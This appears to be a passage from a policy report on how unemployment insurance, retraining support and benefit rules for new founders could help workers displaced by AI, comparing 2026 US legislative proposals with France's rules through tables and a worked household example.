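Displaced workers may also find less demand for what they know how to do. Røed and Skogstrøm found that roughly a quarter of the founders in Norway whose new industry they could observe stayed in exactly the same industry. These founders could do so because one employer had failed while others in the trade still had customers. Even Nokia's engineers had skills that a growing technology industry could use. But a translator who loses a job because clients now use AI can't count on selling translations to the same clients. Past studies of job loss may therefore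 overstate the prospects of people whose whole occupation is shrinking, unless those people can use AI to sell something new.

Retraining also becomes riskier. Suppose a worker can take a job paying 50 a year for ten years, or spend a year on an unpaid course and then earn 60 a year. The course raises total earnings from 500 to 540. But if AI takes over the new occupation after three years and the worker returns to a job paying 50, the total is only 480. If the two outcomes are equally likely, taking the course still yields 510 on average, but a cautious person may refuse it.

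A benefit of 30 during the course would make retraining worthwhile in either case. A promise to pay 20 if the new occupation disappears would also do this, at an average cost of only 10, but the worker would have to get through the year without pay. The insurer would also have to decide whether AI had eliminated the occupation or the worker had failed to find a job in it.

Time limits on benefits would also matter more, because a founder whose business failed after the payments ended might have no occupation to go back to. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses from AI, if they come, would require other policies in addition to unemployment insurance.

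### The labour market in late 2026

US figures do not show mass unemployment caused by AI. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count may be inaccurate because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI when it was a cause. It also leaves out people whom employers did not hire because of AI.

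By 2025, AI had not visibly changed how often Americans start businesses. Fairlie's monthly rate was almost the same as in 2022. The total could be stable even if people were starting more one-person firms in some occupations and fewer businesses in others.

The late-2026 figures show that hiring had stalled even though unemployment was low. Slow hiring makes it riskier to leave a job to start a business, because a founder who fails may wait much longer for another job.

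## What the evidence implies for policy on AI and jobs

By late 2026, members of Congress, think tanks and AI companies had proposed many ways to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, although mass layoffs had not occurred. Most of the proposals would replace lost income. Few specify what happens to the support if someone starts a business, and the French evidence suggests that this rule can matter more than the size of the payment.

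### What economic agency means in practice

People have economic agency to the extent that they can refuse bad work, start projects and abandon them, learn skills, and own assets that earn money. Different kinds of support help with each. People need enough income to keep looking if they refuse a bad job, and something to go back to if they abandon a failing business. Someone taking a course has to pay the rent until it ends, and most low-wage workers can't save enough to own much.

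More purchasing power doesn't always mean more agency. Suppose one person gets $2,000 a month that stops if they take a course or open a business, and another gets $1,500 a month whatever they do. The second person can buy less but has more ways to change their situation.

A benefit can give workers more agency even if they don't start businesses. For example, it can let someone turn down night shifts and take an ordinary day job instead. But there is little evidence of this kind of gain. The guaranteed cash in Illinois and Texas did not measurably improve the quality of recipients' jobs.

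### The risk of depending on transfers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over companies and governments even if everyone has enough money. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, strikes lose their force and governments can raise their revenue from companies that employ hardly anyone. People could lose influence gradually, without any single decision that they could oppose. Losses in one area could also lead to losses in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to shape the law.

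*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Some governments funded by oil invest little in their citizens because their revenue doesn't depend on how productive those citizens are. AI could put many more governments in this position. A basic income would then be fragile, since a government that no longer needed its people could cut it.

There are counterexamples. Many retired people live largely on transfers, and they are among the most influential voters in rich countries, though they may owe some of that influence to younger workers who expect to draw a pension. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still spends heavily on its citizens, but it was an established democracy before the oil was found.

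Helping people start businesses protects them only if the businesses have some bargaining power. A plumber has some because customers would struggle without one. A founder who resells the output of one company's AI has little, because that company can raise its price or sell directly to the same customers. If AI ran most businesses better than people do, support for founders would create few firms that last. People's influence would then depend mainly on their votes and on what they own. Small shareholdings would provide income but little control. If 250 million adults held equal stakes in a national fund, each would have practically no say over its companies.

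### Leisure, care and unpaid projects

Not everyone without paid work is passive. Someone who looks after a parent with dementia, runs a youth football club or writes free software is doing something productive, although it doesn't show up in their income. Leisure doesn't need an economic justification either, since many people work in order to have it.

Philosophers disagree about whether people owe society work in return for support. John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day must find a way to support themselves. Philippe Van Parijs replied in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) that a fair state should not favour the hard worker's idea of a good life over the surfer's. He also argued that when jobs are scarce, having one is an advantage that workers should share with people who don't. This argument is stronger if AI makes jobs scarcer. In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson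 proposed a compromise, a "participation income" for people who work, study, look for work, care for others or volunteer.

None of these positions requires anyone to start a business. Even on Rawls's view, an ordinary job is enough. A policy meant to give people agency should therefore be judged by whether they can start a business if they want to, rather than by how many do.

But people who do valuable unpaid work still face the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A full-time carer may contribute more than many employees, yet can't easily go on strike if the government cuts the payment they live on. A payment that is hard to repeal would protect the carer better than any help for founders.

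### The proposals of 2026

The largest bill is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senate Democrats released as a draft in October 2026. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and create a jobseeker's allowance for people who don't qualify for them, including gig workers. It would also pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them. Its lead sponsor, Ron Wyden, has drafted a separate tax on data centres to fund help for workers.

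The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028. The benefit would replace at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750 if the maximum allowed it, and could earn $250 a week from part-time work before the state reduced the benefit.

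Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, and people who retrain could get up to 26 more. The extra weeks for retraining would make a course easier to afford, but they would not help someone who would rather start a business. Blake considers the bill unlikely to pass because Democrats lack a Senate majority. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

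The bill also has a section on self-employment assistance, the existing programme for claimants who start a business. An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would have required every state to offer it.

The jobseeker's allowance in the 2025 version shows how benefit rules can leave founders with less money when they earn more. It paid $250 a week for up to 26 weeks, or longer in a slump. Recipients lost 75 cents of it for each dollar they earned above $62.50 in a week, and lost all of it once they earned more than $250. A founder who earned $250 in a week would have kept $109 of the allowance, for a total of $359. One who earned $260 would have had only the $260.

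The state would have assessed income week by week, so the allowance would also have depended on when a founder was paid. A founder whose client paid $1,000 once every four weeks would have received $750 in allowance over that time, compared with about $440 for a founder who earned $250 every week. If the 2026 bill keeps these terms, averaging income over several months would be fairer.

Under the 2025 version, people who had previously been self-employed could also count work on reviving their business as job search. People who had always been employees could not, so they would have needed a place in the self-employment assistance programme to start a first business.

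A narrower bipartisan bill, the NO BOSS Act, would open self-employment assistance to everyone claiming unemployment benefits, instead of only those likely to use them up. In *Lankford, Coons Introduce Bill to Help Unemployed Workers Start Small Businesses*, Senator James Lankford's office presents the bill as a response to AI, which the sponsors expect to eliminate jobs but also to make starting a business easier. PRIA's bill tracker entry, *New Opportunities for Business Ownership and Self-Sufficiency Act*, lists the House version as having passed the House.

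According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 6431, New Opportunities for Business Ownership and Self-Sufficiency (NO BOSS) Act* (2026), the House version would let states enrol up to 10 percent of claimants instead of 5 percent. Founders would need state approval for a business plan and a market study, and would have to report their activities weekly. The higher limit would change little, because most states enrol far fewer than 5 percent. Opening the programme to everyone could matter more, since people with good job prospects may also have good business ideas. But only eight states offer the programme, by the committee's count, and the bill would not make the others join.

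Other plans focus on income and job search. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits for more people. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* combines a national minimum benefit with federal wage insurance. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* adds details and costs to another scheme for workers displaced by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues against waiting until the scale of job losses is certain. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reports that Anthropic favours wage insurance, training grants and looser occupational licensing if AI causes only moderate unemployment. Of these, looser licensing helps founders most directly, because some trades require a licence to sell anything.

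In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting people who lose a job choose between the state's unemployment insurance fund and one run by a union or another worker organisation. The chosen fund would pay their benefits with money from the state and help them find work or retrain. Hertel-Fernandez hopes this will strengthen unions and lead displaced workers into good union jobs. Unions may have less interest in helping their members become employers, but membership-based funds can also insure business owners, as Denmark's do.

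Some proposals cover a single risk. Edwards (2026) would enrol people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits. This would protect people who can't afford to continue their employer's plan, but it would create a new entrepreneurship lock if the cover ended when they opened a business. The Fulcrum's *Gig Workers Need a Portable Safety Net* (2026) proposes individual benefit accounts that workers keep when they change jobs. The Ready to Work Act would create paid jobs for the two million Americans who have been unemployed for a long time (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). These jobs would give people an income and recent experience, but less freedom than cash would to choose what they work on.

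The best-known proposals for basic income and shared capital are older. In his 2020 presidential campaign, Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month for every adult, paid for partly by a 10 percent value-added tax. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a national fund. Each year it would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies, in shares, and of private land, in cash, and distribute both to all adults.

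The table compares five American proposals with France's current rules. A plan that builds on American unemployment insurance would require recipients to look for a job unless it changed that rule.

| Scheme | Does support continue if the person starts a business? | Does it cover the self-employed? | Does health cover follow the person? | How fast does support fall as income rises? | Is there a way back after failure? | Who pays? |
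|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's current rules | Yes, up to 60 percent of remaining benefits | Only through a small separate allowance | Yes | By 70 percent of business income, with the withheld days kept for later | Yes, unused benefits | Employers and taxpayers |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Yes, through self-employment assistance | Yes, through the jobseeker's allowance | No | Earnings up to a third of the regular benefit don't count; the 2025 allowance fell by 75 cents per dollar above a quarter of its value | Yes, the jobseeker's allowance | Employers and the Treasury |
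| NO BOSS Act | Yes, for up to 10 percent of claimants | Only if they qualify for regular benefits | No | Business income does not reduce it | Only any weeks of benefit left | Employers |
| Solidarity Insurance | Depends on unemployment law | Depends on unemployment law | Only if a fund adds it | Depends on unemployment law | Depends on unemployment law | Employers, workers and the Treasury |
| Yang's basic income | Yes | Yes | No | It doesn't fall | Yes, payments never stop | Mainly consumers, through a value-added tax |
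| Altman's capital fund | Yes | Yes | No | It doesn't fall | Yes, payments never stop | Large companies and landowners |

The two unconditional schemes protect founders the longest, but they also pay everyone who would never start a business. None of the five would solve the health insurance problem for a founder with a chronic illness. Yang's $1,000 a month is less than the average family premium under COBRA in 2009.

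### Which design choices the evidence supports

In the next table, "tested" means researchers have measured how a very similar rule affects business creation. "Partly tested" means the evidence conflicts, comes from a very different group, or can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other rules that changed with it. "Inferred" means the case depends mainly on theory or on research about something else.

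| Design choice | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let unemployed founders keep their benefits | Business creation rose after the French reform, and self-employment rose in two American trials that also offered advice | Tested |
| Reduce the benefit gradually as the business earns more | France did this as part of the same reform | Partly tested |
| Let failed founders claim their unused benefits | The French reform included this right, and a longer right to return to a job raised self-employment among Canadian mothers | Partly tested |
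| Offer a lump sum as an alternative | Lump sums did at least as well as monthly payments in Kenya | Partly tested |
| Provide health cover that doesn't depend on a job | Business ownership rose at 65, but studies of later reforms conflict | Partly tested |
| Encourage people to start early in a spell of unemployment | German founders with longer benefits waited longer and had lower sales | Partly tested |
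| Help people whatever the cause of their job loss | An American programme for trade-related job losses missed many workers | Inferred |
| Extend support automatically when jobs become hard to find | A failed founder needs longer to find work in a slump | Inferred |
| Guarantee support for longer if an occupation disappears | Kenyan villages with a longer guarantee had more business activity | Inferred |
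| Give people shares in AI companies | Alaska's dividend did not reduce employment, but it is too small to test whether ownership gives people more influence | Inferred |

Whether to help everyone or only people displaced by AI is one of the most disputed policy choices. Suppose an insurance company cuts 100 clerks after its sales fall and it buys new software. The company and the clerks might not know which jobs would have survived without the software. Officials running an AI-only programme would have to decide who had lost their job to AI, and they would probably turn away some people who had.

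America has already tried limiting help to workers who lost their jobs for a particular reason, in that case foreign competition. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that this programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. The Economic Policy Institute says an AI-only programme could be vulnerable whenever Congress had to renew it. A narrow programme would cost less, and voters may find it fairer to tax AI companies for harm that AI has caused. But a tax on AI companies could also fund help for workers who lost their jobs for other reasons.

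There is a good case for automatic extensions because job losses from automation tend to come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research finding that up to 90 percent of these losses occur in the first year of a recession. Congress may take months to respond to a recession, but a rule it has already passed can take effect at once.

The overall unemployment rate, the usual trigger, could miss a shock that hits only a few occupations. If three million more Americans lost office jobs and couldn't find others, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to just under 6 percent, far below the 8.5 percent at which the Senate draft would pay a full year of benefits. For founders, a better trigger might be how long people with similar experience take to find a new job, because that determines how much a founder would lose if the business failed.

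### One household under two schemes

One member of a couple loses their job, and the other earns $18,000 a year. The unemployed partner could spend six months finding a new job that pays $3,000 a month. Or they could start a business that has a 50% chance of earning $5,000 a month for the rest of the year and a 50% chance of earning nothing.

The first scheme pays $2,000 a month for up to a year and stops if the person starts a business. The second also pays for up to a year, but it keeps paying people who start a business and tops up low business income to the level of the benefit. Its monthly benefit is slightly lower so that the two schemes cost the same.

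To see how much less, suppose the scheme has 100 claimants. Ninety-four have no business in mind, five would start one under either scheme, and one would start one only with the top-up. That is similar to the French case, where only about one in six founders who drew the benefit started because of the 2001 reform. Assume that all six businesses have the same odds of success. The scheme that stops paying when someone starts a business pays 95 people $2,000 a month for six months, or $1.14 million in total. The scheme with the top-up pays 94 people for six months and has to support half of the six founders for a full year. For the same total, it can pay $1,900 a month.

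The couple would start the business only if they received the top-up. The table shows their options over a year, using the same logarithmic utility function as the earlier examples.

| | Benefit stops | Low business income topped up |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| Household income if the person looks for a job | $48,000 | $47,400 |
| Household income if the business succeeds | $78,000 | $78,000 |
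| Household income if the business fails | $18,000 | $40,800 |
| Guaranteed income worth as much as trying the business | $37,500 | $56,400 |
| Choice | Look for a job | Start the business |

The person earns $18,000 in the year by looking for a job, not counting benefits, and an average of $30,000 by starting the business. The second scheme pays a 5 percent lower benefit, but it changes the decision because the person still receives the money if the business fails.

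The couple would also start the business if they looked two years ahead, as long as a failed founder could find a job six months into the second year. If they expected nobody to be hiring that year, they would choose the job search even with the top-up, because the benefit would have run out. Extending the top-up for a second year would lead them to choose the business again, at extra cost to the fund. This is the main reason to make support for founders last longer when an occupation is disappearing.

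### The case against favouring founders

The example leaves out the effect on other businesses. If the couple's firm took more than $12,000 a year from its competitors, the economy would have gained nothing from the change. Crowding out was substantial in France, and it could be worse after AI eliminates an occupation if many people with the same skills open the same kind of business.

Most of the top-up money also goes to people who would have started a business anyway. In the example, founders receive an average of $68,400 in total, of which $57,000 goes to five such people. The 94 job seekers help to pay for this by giving up $600 each. Founders who use such schemes are often better off already, as people who resign under the French scheme tend to be. A warehouse worker could end up with a smaller benefit so that a manager can open a consultancy. A cap like France's limits the windfall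 but disadvantages founders whose businesses grow slowly.

Some people are not suited to the risk of self-employment. People who are too optimistic about their chances, as some Danish business owners seemed to be, may respond too readily to a guarantee. Others would struggle with an unpredictable income even if it could never fall below the floor. An employment office under pressure to cut unemployment might push these people into self-employment, which would reduce their agency.

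Help finding another job may also be better value for most people who lose theirs. American wage insurance got older workers back to work sooner and more than paid for itself, though it works only if employers are still hiring.

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm oppose any expansion of safety nets because they believe that earlier ones failed and that new ones could idle millions of workers. The wage insurance results are evidence against the claim that such programmes always fail. Whether a new programme would idle millions depends on its size. Guaranteed cash lowered employment by about 4 percentage points in Illinois and Texas, so a similar payment would need about 50 million recipients to take two million people out of work. A basic income for all adults would reach far more people than that, though the effect on richer people might be smaller.

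Most of these objections apply more strongly to special grants for founders than to letting founders keep a benefit they already qualify for. An unemployment fund could treat $1,000 of business income like $1,000 of part-time wages, and let people who close a business claim their remaining weeks of benefits. This would remove the penalty for starting a business without paying anyone extra to start one. Job seekers would still bear some of the cost, as the fall from $2,000 to $1,900 shows, even though most would never use this right.
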